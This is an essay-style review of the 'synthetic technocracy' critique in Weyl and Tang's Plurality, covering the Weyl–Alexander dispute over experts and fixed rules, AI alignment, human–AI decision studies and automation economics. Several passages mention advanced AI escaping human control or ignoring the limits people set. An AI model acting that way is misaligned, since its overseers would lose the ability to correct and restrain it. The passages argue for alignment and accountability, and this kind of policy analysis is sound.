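# Synthetic Technocracy: The Critique of AI-Run Governance in Weyl and Tang's Plurality

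## What "synthetic technocracy" means and where the label came from

Synthetic technocracy is a possible future in which advanced artificial intelligence produces most of what people need, and experts or the AI systems themselves settle many questions that politics used to settle. The name comes from a computer game. The economist E. Glen Weyl brought it into political writing in 2022. In *Plurality*, a 2024 book on technology and democracy, Weyl and Tang used it for one of the two futures they want to avoid.

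Weyl founded RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes new democratic and market institutions, and leads a research group at Microsoft. Audrey Tang served as Taiwan's first digital minister from 2016 to 2024, according to New America's *How Technology Can Reinvigorate Democracy*. Weyl and Tang wrote *Plurality* in the open on GitHub, a site where people share and edit code and text, and released it into the public domain. The book's *About the Authors* credits dozens of volunteers around the world with most of the work. RadicalxChange announced the publication in May 2024.

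### Three governments from a strategy game

In *Civilization VI*, the player leads a people from prehistory onwards and chooses its technologies and form of government. The expansion *Gathering Storm*, released in February 2019, added three near-future governments: Corporate Libertarianism, Digital Democracy and Synthetic Technocracy. All three have drawbacks. Synthetic Technocracy provides electric power and speeds up city projects, but it reduces the country's tourism by a tenth.

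The *Synthetic Technocracy* entry in the game's built-in encyclopaedia, the Civilopedia, defines technocracy as government by experts in the technical details of specific issues. In the synthetic kind, those experts "could include non-human agents". AI technocrats would supposedly be fairer than human ones, because they have few interests of their own at stake, and more comprehensive, because they can weigh more factors. The entry also lists dangers, including wrong assumptions in the machine's moral code and a lack of accountability. A companion entry, *Optimization Imperative*, describes a strongly centralised state that has to prove it is producing the greatest good for the greatest number, with a "disinterested AI" as the gatekeeper against abuse.

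Weyl (2022), in *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century*, adopted all three names and applied them to living people, books and organisations. He thought that only ideologies with a coherent vision of future technology were likely to thrive, and that the game happened to divide the possibilities sensibly. He tried to describe each camp as its members would, openly identified with digital democracy, and expected most readers to fall somewhere in between.

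Weyl's synthetic technocrats expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all kinds of mental work, within decades. They believe it will end scarcity and the need for most people to have jobs. In their view, the remaining problems are that the machines might pursue the wrong goals and that the new wealth might go to too few people. They regard both as technical problems with technical solutions, which is the most technocratic belief in the profile. But the profile does not yet make machines or engineers the rulers. Under the heading "site of sovereignty", where Weyl recorded who holds final authority in each vision, he put global humanity or traditional nation states.

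### The vision as the book describes it

*Plurality* shortens the name to "Technocracy". (Here and below, lowercase "technocracy" means the older and more general idea of leaving most of government to trained experts.) The book defines the term in *A Widening Gulf*, the chapter that introduces the three visions. The definition is a series of steps, each creating the problem that the next one addresses.

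Synthetic technocracy starts from AGI, machines so capable that human thinking, individual or collective, has little measurable use left. Such machines make material goods cheap and abundant. Plurality calls this "Moore's Law for Everything", a phrase borrowed from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that refers to the long trend of computer chips doubling in power for the same price about every two years. Because the small group that controls the AI may keep most of the value it creates, technocracy includes redistribution, usually through a universal basic income, a regular payment to every person without conditions. AI could also escape human control and threaten human survival, so supporters of technocracy want strong and often centralised control over who has access to it, together with alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to serve.

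Corporate libertarianism, which the book calls "Libertarianism", is the view that cryptography and network protocols will replace collective politics. People would hold money, trade and form communities beyond the reach of governments, and would rely on the freedom to leave as their protection against abuse. Plurality associates this vision with the communities around Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, and names the investor Peter Thiel as its central intellectual leader.

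Digital democracy, which Weyl and Tang also call plurality and often write as ⿻, is their own programme. It would use technology to help diverse groups deliberate, decide and cooperate, for instance with software that summarises what thousands of people have written so that they can hold a discussion. Authority would lie with many overlapping groups, old and new. Weyl gave Estonia, Taiwan and Wikipedia as models.

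### Control over AI or rule by AI

The book's definition of Technocracy includes centralised control over AI but does not specify who exercises it. An elected parliament could set the basic income, and an elected government could license the most powerful AI systems, as governments license nuclear reactors. On this literal, or weak, reading, Technocracy is an economic and safety programme for a world with AGI that is compatible with several political systems.

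On the strong reading, AI and a small elite make the decisions and everybody else has little say. The book also supports this reading. A later chapter, *Living in a ⿻ World*, says Technocrats want a single AI planning system to replace today's untidy administration, and the book's home page opposes "centralized AI governance". Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a contributor to the book, put the strong reading most plainly in his review, *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (Buterin, 2024). He described a mechanism, run by AI and a small human elite, that produces plenty and gives everyone enough to live well, while political input from outside the elite is considered unimportant. He thanked Weyl and Tang for discussing the piece with him, so this is hardly a hostile caricature. But the definition he was paraphrasing does not include the clause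 about political input.

The strong reading follows from the weak one only if people's right to decide depends on how well they decide. On that premise, if human thinking has little use left, there seems to be little reason to consult voters. But someone who expects machines to outperform people at everything can reject the premise and hold that a society's choices belong to its members, whether or not a machine would choose better. So an argument against rule by AI does not automatically apply to a person who wants AGI, a dividend and strict safety rules. The critic has to show either that this person accepts the premise or that the programme would bring about rule by AI whatever its supporters intend.

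### Who belongs to the camp

Weyl's long 2022 list of leading figures included people who build AI or invest in it, such as Altman and the investor Reid Hoffman. It also included people best known for warning about AI, namely the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Others on the list were the journalist Ezra Klein, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Scott Alexander, whose blog is a meeting place for the "rationalist" community. Weyl also identified a "Chinese faction" and named the scholar Feng Xiang as its representative.

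The book's list only partly overlaps with this one. Altman and Hoffman remain, joined by Elon Musk "until recently". Klein now appears with the commentators Matthew Yglesias and Noah Smith as representatives of a toned-down version. The Chinese group has grown to include Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, the economist Yu Yongding and the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. The book drops Yudkowsky, Russell and Alexander, which makes the camp more coherent. Oddly, though, the danger of AI escaping control is still central to the definition, while two of the people who did most to warn of it are no longer listed.

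The label does not fit everyone it is applied to equally well. Most of the AI figures expect machines to overtake people and consider this the most important fact about the future, but they disagree sharply about what to do. *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev's study of how competing pictures of AI risk shape regulation, puts those who stress catastrophic AGI scenarios in one group and those who want to unleash AI in another. By that division, Yudkowsky and Altman are hard to group together. Weyl's profile described synthetic technocrats as wanting to reach AGI quickly, which is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky came to argue. Sunstein is an odd fit because he made his name with work on regulation and "nudges", which is technocracy in the ordinary sense and does not require AGI.

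Alexander had objected to this kind of classification during an earlier quarrel with Weyl. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, he denied that he was defending technocracy against democracy and argued that formal expertise works better in some situations and local knowledge in others. His position barely fits the weak reading and does not fit the strong one.

According to Plurality, technocratic ideas in China rely strongly on the Marxist notion of central planning, but Ma's remarks only partly fit this description. In a speech quoted in Kekenet's *大数据有望让计划经济复活* (roughly, "Big data may revive the planned economy"), he predicted in a single sentence that big data would make the market smarter and make it possible "to finally achieve a planned economy".

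The government plan is just as mixed. DigiChina's English translation, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), lists "Market-Dominant" among four basic principles and gives companies the primary role in choosing technical routes and developing product standards. Another principle cites the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings as a strength. The plan sets targets, such as a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan by 2030, but this is industrial policy rather than central planning. It comes closer to the strong reading on public order, where it predicts that AI will forecast threats to social stability, detect changes in group psychology, and take the initiative in responding. Governing with such tools is very different from a Californian proposal to send everyone a cheque.

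Weyl and Tang concede in passing that Technocracy and Libertarianism "can be seen as ideological caricatures". It is safest to treat the label as the name of a position that a person may hold in part, and to judge how much of it they hold by reading what they proposed.

### Who decides in Altman's proposal

Altman is the best test, since both lists include him and the book defines Technocracy with his phrase. His March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" opens much as the book's definition does (Altman, 2021). He predicts that software that can think will do more and more of the work people now do, the price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero, and power will shift from workers to the owners of capital. He warns that most people will end up worse off unless policy changes.

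Altman's remedy is an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual payment in money and shares. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax itself. Taxing the remaining $136 trillion or so at 2.5% would raise about $3.4 trillion a year, which is roughly the $13,500 he promised each of 250 million adults.

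People make every decision in this scheme. Congress would pass a law phasing in the tax, which would reach its full rate only once the economy had grown by half. Federal assessors or local governments would value the land, and would have to revise their figures when sale prices were unusual. Citizens would spend the money as they liked. Altman also wanted strong government leadership to balance the desire for rising share prices with the environment and human rights. The essay treats AI as a source of wealth and gives it no role in government, so on the strong reading it is not an example of Technocracy.

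Altman's proposal does show some distrust of majorities. He worried that people would keep voting themselves more money, so he proposed a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax. That would take an important question out of ordinary politics. Still, constitutions often do this, and a very broad majority would have to agree to the limit, because an American amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states.

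A better complaint is that Altman gives voters no say in whether to build such machines, or which kinds. He called the technological revolution "unstoppable" and asked the public to prepare for it and share in the proceeds. Critics who care about democratic control can object to this without claiming that a computer would rule.

### A legal scholar's use of the three visions

Papadaki (2025) later applied this division to law in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?*, asking which of the three ideologies could justify the use of AI in a democracy. She concluded that none could do so alone, but saw them as complementary. Technocracy lets experts use their expertise, libertarianism gives companies room to invent, and digital democracy can restore governments' lost legitimacy. In her view, even digital democracy should assist existing institutions, not replace them.

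She reached this peaceable result by widening the first category, technocracy, to include the sociologist Max Weber's ideal of formal, impersonal law and the high-level bureaucracy of the European Union. She credited the EU with an integrated market and decades of peace, but argued that it never produced a *demos*, a body of active citizens, and that taking disputed questions away from voters strengthened movements such as the one behind Brexit. Her present-day cases are similarly modest. They are public authorities in Europe that use algorithms to open tax fraud investigations or allocate welfare benefits.

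Papadaki is persuasive about technocracy of this sort. A welfare office that uses an algorithm still answers to a minister, and the minister to a parliament, so expertise and democracy can each correct the other. Technocracy on the weak reading could work the same way, with elected bodies setting the dividend and the safety rules, but on the strong reading it could not, because it treats the views of non-experts as unimportant and so has no use for democracy, whose purpose is to collect them.

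## Weyl's argument against technocracy and the dispute it started, 2019 to 2021

Weyl's case against rule by AI grew out of his earlier case against rule by experts. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) criticised technocracy in general, especially its faith in formal methods that "optimize" social outcomes. He had economists, technology companies and the rationalist community in mind more than civil servants. The rationalist community is a network of blogs and meet-ups that formed around the writing of Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Weyl also criticised AI alignment and his own field, mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises auctions, voting rules and other fixed procedures.

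### The argument and its evidence

Weyl's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every formal system leaves out something important. A model has to simplify to be useful, and a map as large as the country would help nobody.
2. The people who build these systems are a small and unrepresentative part of society, so they tend to overlook the same things. They also tend to defend their own interests, often in technical language.
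3. Outsiders often know what the experts have missed, but can tell them only through narrow channels such as votes, bids and "likes", or by judging the final outcome. By then the harm has happened.
4. Experts should therefore design systems that outsiders can understand and criticise from the start.

In support of the third premise, Weyl pointed out that experts communicate with each other through papers, seminars and conversation, not through channels as narrow as votes and "likes". If votes and "likes" could convey everything that matters, experts could rely on them too.

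Weyl's historical evidence is uneven. He blamed the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s on a planning circle so isolated that it dismissed early warnings as nationalist tricks and punished those who gave them. Historians dispute his view that Soviet leaders did not intend the deaths. Either way, the failure he described came from a dictatorship punishing bad news and had little to do with formal methods.

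The Phillips curve is a better example. Mid-century economists used the historical relationship between unemployment and inflation to steer the economy, but in the 1970s both were high at once. Businesses had adapted to the policy, and the model did not allow for that. But experts sometimes find their own blind spots, even if governments do not listen in time. Robert Lucas, who explained the mistake, was an economist, as were Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who had warned of it in the late 1960s.

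The first premise is true, but parliaments, juries and town meetings also overlook things. The premise counts against formal methods only if they overlook more than these bodies do or if their mistakes are harder to correct, and Weyl's most original point was about correction.

### Optimality, fidelity and legibility

Weyl wanted designers to balance three aims. Optimality is how well a system performs by the standards of its own model. Fidelity is how closely the model matches the world. Legibility is how far people outside the expert group can understand and criticise the system. He thought technocrats pursue optimality, are often willing to improve fidelity, and mostly ignore legibility.

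Spectrum auctions, in which governments sell the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies, show how the aims conflict. In the textbook model, each company knows what a licence is worth to it and cares about nothing else. A simple rule then works very well, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A company that values the licence at $100 million can do no better than bid $100 million. A lower bid might lose the licence and would not reduce the price if it won, while a higher bid might make the company pay more than the licence is worth. So every company bids its true value, and the one that values the licence most gets it.

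Real companies may have to work hard to find out what a licence is worth. They also care which rivals win, and they may coordinate their bids. Designers can improve fidelity by adding rules for all this, but each new rule makes the auction harder for outsiders to follow. Someone who knows that a bidder is exploiting a loophole may not understand the rules well enough to point it out. Specialists who do understand them can sell their advice. Weyl believed that this had already happened, and that friends of the designers had profited at the taxpayer's expense. He contrasted these auctions with property websites that post prices. Those are less efficient in theory, but anyone can use them.

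Weyl would accept a small loss of legibility in return for a large gain in fidelity or optimality, if designers could soon repair the loss. But nobody can measure this trade-off, and Weyl admitted that legibility is hard to define formally. He mentioned one attempt to define which mechanisms are "obvious" to use, which would class chess as obvious and ordinary conversation as extremely complicated. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an auction is legible enough, and Weyl gave no way to settle the disagreement.

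### AI alignment and the genius dictator

Weyl saw AI alignment as technocracy taken further. In his view, an AI is a formal system that a narrow social class builds according to its own idea of the good. If that class can never express everything that matters in its formal language, then alignment is "inherently insoluble on the terms in which it has been posed".

Weyl compared AI alignment to a "genius dictator alignment problem", the problem of making sure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. Most supporters of democracy would reject the question because they think there should be no dictator, and they would judge how friendly one was mainly by how much power he gave away. Weyl wanted institutions that stop any small group of people or machines from holding extremely disproportionate power, and he expected them to resemble the institutions that restrain states and big companies.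 He also wanted AI systems to be legible, so that the people dealing with them would know their goals and how they fail. His argument did not assume that machines are inferior to people, since he would also object to the child of any particular family ruling the world.

This argument makes a claim about knowledge and a claim about power. The first is that a narrow group cannot fully formalise the good, and the second is that nobody should hold so much power, however good their goals are.

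The claim about knowledge did not fit all alignment work even in 2019. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought for longer, so that no one would have to specify what is good in advance.

Leading AI companies now rely heavily on ordinary prose to describe how their models should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised partly in response to outside feedback (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI calls the document a "formal framework" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), but it is formal in the sense of official, not mathematical. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is also prose. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved away from a simple list of principles and now explains its reasons so that Claude can use judgment in new situations.

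AI companies also train models on human judgments, without anyone having to define a good answer. Typically, people compare two answers and choose the better one, the company trains a second model to predict their choices, and it then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

So these companies are not attempting what Weyl called impossible, but the group in charge is still narrow. Company staff write the documents and the instructions for the people who compare answers, and a choice between two answers conveys as little information as a vote or a "like". Prose can express more than a formula, but only what its writers thought of. Weyl's claim survives in the weaker form that a small group will miss things other people know to be important. That is a good reason to consult widely and keep revising, but it does not make alignment insoluble, just as a doctor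 can be good without a complete theory of health.

The claim about power does not depend on the claim about knowledge. Even if a company learned exactly what everybody wanted and built an AI that acted on it, people could still object that they had no way to remove the AI. They would also have to trust the company's claim that it had succeeded.

The debate over Anthropic's constitution shows that good written values do not settle who is in charge. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, argues that the constitution does not constrain the company and does not govern the version of Claude the American military uses. In February 2026, according to the same article, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused.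 Voters had no direct say in either position. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* accepts that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic has not addressed who is in charge of amending it.

Still, limiting power does not make alignment unnecessary. Courts can restrain a ruler only if soldiers and officials obey the courts, and an AI far more capable than the people around it might ignore the limits they set. Its makers would have to give it goals that include accepting those limits, which is an alignment problem. An AI that passed Weyl's own test by reliably giving its power away would be a great success for alignment.

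### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in January 2021. He declined to discuss the section on AI, saying that it would be kinder to everyone to pass over it, so he left the dictator comparison unanswered. His main complaint was that Weyl had packed five separate questions into the word "technocracy":

- Does someone plan the system from above, or does it evolve from below?
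- Does a fixed rule make the decision, or human judgment?
- Is the government autocratic or democratic?
- Does expert opinion prevail, or popular opinion?
- Do the planners consult the people whom the policy will affect?

The answers can differ. For example, a majority may support a farming plan that no farmer was asked about. An election is democratic, but it also follows a fixed rule, because officials count the votes and the larger number wins.

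Once the questions are separate, some of Weyl's examples no longer support his conclusion. Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no formal training in urban planning. Oscar Niemeyer did not run a controlled trial before he designed Brasília. Their failures are poor evidence against policies that researchers have tested in experiments.

Alexander also noticed that Weyl had reversed the meaning of "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State*, a book by the political scientist James C. Scott that Weyl relied on. Scott meant how easily officials can read a society, while Weyl meant how easily a society can understand the officials' plans. In Scott's cases, as Alexander read them, the plans were easy to explain. Anyone could see the advantages of a grid of roads, while residents could say only that it did not feel like home. This is a real difficulty for Weyl, because a plan can be easy to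 understand and still be bad.

Alexander offered five counterexamples, each described in the language that critics use against technocrats: compulsory vaccination, school desegregation, the American interstate highways, climate policy and coronavirus lockdowns. Vaccination is his best case, because the experts who trusted their models over popular protest were right. In nineteenth-century England, the protests drew tens of thousands of people.

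The others are weaker. *On Scott contra Weyl*, a commentary on the exchange, objects that desegregation followed a long protest movement and rested on a moral decision about equality rather than a cost-benefit calculation. It adds that the highway planners changed their routes after public outcry. It also calls cap and trade, a market in permits to pollute, "pretty dead" in America and Europe, but this is wrong about the European Union, which has run one since 2005.

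### Fixed rules and the Goldberg rule

Alexander was most interested in the choice between rules and judgment, and argued that rules are useful because they are rigid. Politicians who draw electoral districts by judgment tend to favour their own party, while a program that divides a state into compact shapes leaves little room for this. American universities adopted "holistic" admissions in the 1920s, he wrote, because entrance tests were letting in more Jews than the universities wanted. A rule's designer may be biased, but can express that bias only crudely, and everyone can inspect the result, which is not possible with an admissions officer's intuition.

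His most striking evidence was the Goldberg rule, a formula for telling psychotic from neurotic patients. He wrote that the formula was more accurate than doctors, and that even doctors who had it usually did worse than the formula alone.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reported how accurately 29 clinical psychologists and a formula judged 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists judged each patient from the results of a personality questionnaire. The formula added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation with the patient's actual diagnosis, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. The formula scored 0.44, the best psychologist 0.39, the typical one 0.28 and the worst 0.14. The formula also beat the typical psychologist in six of the seven settings.

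So Alexander was right about the formula and the clinicians. But these figures don't cover psychologists who use the formula, so they do not support his second claim. The formula's correlation of 0.44 also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and the "actual diagnosis" was itself a human judgment.

Goldberg also found that consulting more people improved accuracy, a result more helpful to Weyl. When he averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists, their accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.35 because many individual errors cancelled out, though the formula was still more accurate.

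More recent research has tested the second claim directly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was the better of the two, but when the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46.

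One set of experiments they discuss shows both patterns. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

The pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they found that people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the authors checked only small samples by hand.

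How people and AI combine their work also matters. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though other differences between the experiments may explain this. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI systems did better than either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes.

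Alexander's second claim therefore holds when the machine is better at the task and a person makes the final decision. He said he did not know whether it carried over to decisions about society. There is good reason for doubt, because all these experiments needed an agreed measure of success, and in politics people often disagree about what counts as success.

### Weyl's answer

Alexander published Weyl's answer on his blog as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*. Weyl conceded that he had a limited grasp of rationalists' beliefs. But he found it odd to be treated as an opponent of mechanisms when he was best known for designing them, and said that the 2019 essay criticized himself as much as anyone. He added that Alexander had overlooked his more recent examples, including the spectrum auctions, and Alexander agreed that he had.

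Weyl also rejected two of the counterexamples. He argued that desegregation had grown out of decades of activism, and that Taiwan, where Audrey Tang had helped lead the response, had handled the coronavirus best. He said Tang had been immersed in Silicon Valley's rationalist movement and repulsed by it. Alexander replied that Tang seemed to have been in California around 2000, before the rationalist community existed.

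Weyl's answer on rules and judgment was weaker. He said that "mechanism" is just a word one group uses to present its own way of reasoning as uniquely unbiased. That may be true of some economists, but it does not explain why a formula made more accurate diagnoses than the clinicians did.

The two men were also thinking of different kinds of rules. Alexander's were simple, such as compact districts, a test score or a sum of five numbers. Anybody can check them, which makes them legible in Weyl's sense. Weyl worried about auctions that hardly any outsider can follow. A person can consistently prefer simple public rules to both complicated rules and private discretion. Even simple rules involve political choices, such as whether to count prisoners and non-citizens when drawing districts. Weyl was right that people should be able to argue about those choices in their own words.

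### Was Weyl a technocrat himself?

*Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, accused Weyl himself of technocracy. It cited a coronavirus plan that he had helped write at Harvard in April 2020. The plan's key points did not mention masks, vaccines or experiments, and relied on local health authorities to run testing and contact tracing. They also claimed a consensus was emerging about what to do, which the post's author took as a denial of uncertainty.

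Commenters thought this unfair. They pointed out that the full plan called for faster research on vaccines and treatments, set a target of 20 million tests a day, and discussed how to organise the work locally. Experts did write the plan for officials to carry out, but that is true of almost any pandemic plan, and Weyl and his coauthors published theirs for everyone to criticise.

Weyl had made a stronger case against himself in 2019, when he wrote that he had a highly technocratic background and that *Radical Markets*, his book with Eric Posner, showed many of the attitudes he was criticising. None of this refutes his argument, since people can be right about faults they share. But it shows why the lack of a measure for legibility matters. Without one, a critic can call other people's designs technocratic and exempt his own.

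His remedy was also vague. *On Scott contra Weyl* finds his diagnosis sensible but doubts that ordinary citizens want to spend time answering policy questions. It adds that almost no existing design is both accurate about the world and easy to understand.

### What Weyl withdrew in October 2021

In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, Weyl (2021) wrote that he had singled out the rationalists for attack partly out of guilt and shame at having once thought as they did. He said he had also confused them with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and with Silicon Valley as a whole. He now saw the technology industry as mostly less intellectual and more interested in money than the rationalists.

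He called the essay "more a confession and warning than an apology" and did not take back his arguments, many of which he still considered reasonable. His dislike of most rationalist writing had grown. He had also become more worried about the technology industry, which he now saw as the world's greatest unaccountable concentration of power.

The retraction did change who Weyl's opponents were. He now described the rationalists as possible allies in limiting the race to invest in more capable AI, because they took its dangers seriously. But in his 2022 classification he put Yudkowsky and Alexander in the same camp as Sam Altman, whose company was a leader in that race.

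## The book's case against Technocracy, 2020 to 2024

Weyl's dispute with the rationalists was mostly about experts and fixed rules. During the same years, he and several colleagues developed a criticism of the AI industry that became the core of the book's case against Technocracy.

### Objections to autonomous AI

In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, published in WIRED in 2020, Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier began with the common worry that China would win the AI race because its government could collect data freely and direct resources centrally. Lanier and Weyl objected to the goal of the race. They argued that "AI" is less a set of techniques than a belief that machines designed by a small technical elite should become independent of people and eventually replace them. People who hold this belief easily overlook the people whose writing, pictures and labels the machines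 learn from.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, made the target more exact. The seven authors, Weyl among them, criticised what they called "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the leading companies pursue it. They found three commitments in the stated aims of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory:

- **Human competition.** Developers measure success by whether a machine matches and then surpasses people.
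- **Autonomy.** The machine should work without human input or oversight.
- **Centralization.** Money and decisions end up with a small group of engineers.

The paper treated centralization as a result of the other two commitments, not as an aim. If developers get credit for what a machine does on its own, they look more successful when they spend more on the machine and involve fewer people. Microsoft had invested $1 billion through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. The paper estimated that this was roughly as much capital per employee as the Soviet planning agency directed in 1975. Unlike the Soviet agency, though, OpenAI had to find customers and could not give factories orders.

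Siddarth and colleagues thought neural networks were useful in the right hands, but they wanted more money for tools that help people think and cooperate. They gave personal computers, search engines and social networks as examples of what such a tradition can produce. Two of these examples weaken their argument about centralization. Search and social networking are now among the most concentrated businesses in the world, although neither began as an attempt to replace people. Whatever its inventors intended, a technology can concentrate power because it is expensive to run or because people want to use the same service as everyone else.

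### Technology as a choice

Altman had called the AI revolution "unstoppable". In Plurality, Weyl and Tang reply that societies choose the direction of technology, mainly through what they fund. They point out that China, Russia, Estonia and Taiwan have built very different systems with the tools of the same period. They also recall that commentators in the 1980s expected an AI revolution, but the personal computer defined the decade. They attribute the surge of private money into AI and cryptocurrency in the 2010s to earlier decisions by public research funders, who had turned away from the work that produced personal computers and the internet.

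This account fits awkwardly with another complaint in the same chapter. Weyl and Tang write that democratic governments played almost no part in the breakthroughs behind today's large AI models, and that Altman and Musk, by their own account, first sought public money for OpenAI and turned to private investors after repeated refusals. Both accounts can be true if public research laid the foundations decades earlier. But in that case private investors made the recent choices, and democracies left the decision to them more than they chose the wrong path themselves.

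The example of the 1980s also complicates the argument, because funders spent heavily on AI then and got little for it. Computers were too slow and data too scarce. Results attract funding as well as depend on it, so a government that moved its research budget to a different kind of technology would not necessarily get one as powerful.

Each country's choices about AI also depend on what other countries do. Weyl and Tang acknowledge that societies with large pools of data and capital seem to pull ahead in AI, and that this pushes other societies to allow the same concentration. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that technology has only one possible path, but it does not address what a single country would lose by leaving that path while its rivals stay on it.

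### Slow growth and rising inequality

Weyl and Tang argue that the chosen path has produced poor economic results. They compare a "Golden Age" of American growth, from about the 1920s to the 1970s, with the "Digital Stagnation" that followed. Their measure is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by increases in labour and capital. Economists usually use it as a proxy for technological progress.

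The numbers come from the economist Robert Gordon, who estimated in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03% between 1994 and 2004, then fell to 0.40% in the following decade. Inequality rose as growth slowed. In the Golden Age, incomes grew at about the same rate for nearly everyone and a little more slowly at the very top. In the later period, only the incomes of the top 1% grew faster than the earlier average.

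Weyl and Tang connect these trends with technology through the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks for people. In "Automation and New Tasks" (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Weyl and Tang describe the rise in displacement as slight and the fall in reinstatement as dramatic, but on these figures displacement changed more.

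Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred when machines had taken over tasks from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers. After adjusting for changes in prices and wages, they counted an unexplained fall in that share as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. A company that gained market power and kept more of its income as profit could therefore be counted as a case of automation. According to Siddarth and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo later used a different method and attributed 50% to 70% of the rise in American wage inequality to automation.

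Even if all these estimates are right, they are weak evidence against Technocracy. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that the automation of those decades did not use today's AI, though they trace it to a robotics tradition that grew out of AI research in the 1980s. Gordon thinks the slowdown came because electricity, running water and the combustion engine transformed life in ways that could happen only once. His explanation does not involve a vision of AI. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) was also more cautious than the book. He found no conclusive evidence that AI's social costs were imminent or substantial, and thought they would come from how companies and governments use AI, not from its nature.

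Weyl and Tang concede that personal computers, the internet and smartphones fit neither Technocracy nor Libertarianism, because these inventions extended what people could do and connected them to each other. This hurts their case more than they seem to notice. If the most important technologies of the period belonged to neither camp, it is hard to maintain that Technocracy dominated technology at the time. Growth was also slow during most of the years in which these tools spread. Weyl and Tang could reply that it would have been slower without them, and the recovery between 1994 and 2004, when the internet reached most offices, gives this reply some support. But it is difficult to sort fifty years of inventions by the vision behind them, because the same machine can augment some people and displace others, as the computer did when it helped economists and replaced typists.

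It is strange to blame Technocracy for inequality when its programme includes a basic income, which the United States never had. Siddarth and colleagues answer that promises of later redistribution are not credible when the companies making them do little to share power or income now. This objection is serious, because people whose work nobody needs have lost one of their main means of bargaining for a dividend. But it is a prediction about politics, which past productivity figures cannot test.

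Studies published in 2025 suggest that language models can both help people do their work and automate it, the two uses the book contrasts. "Generative AI at Work", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer support workers who received suggested replies from an AI system. The workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues reported that, in American payroll records, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to automate tasks rather than help people do them. These findings support Weyl and Tang's view that the direction of technology matters for workers, but not their link between automation and slow growth, because neither study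 measured the productivity of the whole economy.

### One planner and many social circles

The book's third argument is about knowledge. According to Plurality, Technocrats imagine a single, rational AI planning system that rises above local and social differences and gives "unbiased" answers to any economic or social problem. Weyl and Tang object that such a system would at best hide those differences and at worst erase them. They value the differences in themselves and think good decisions need them.

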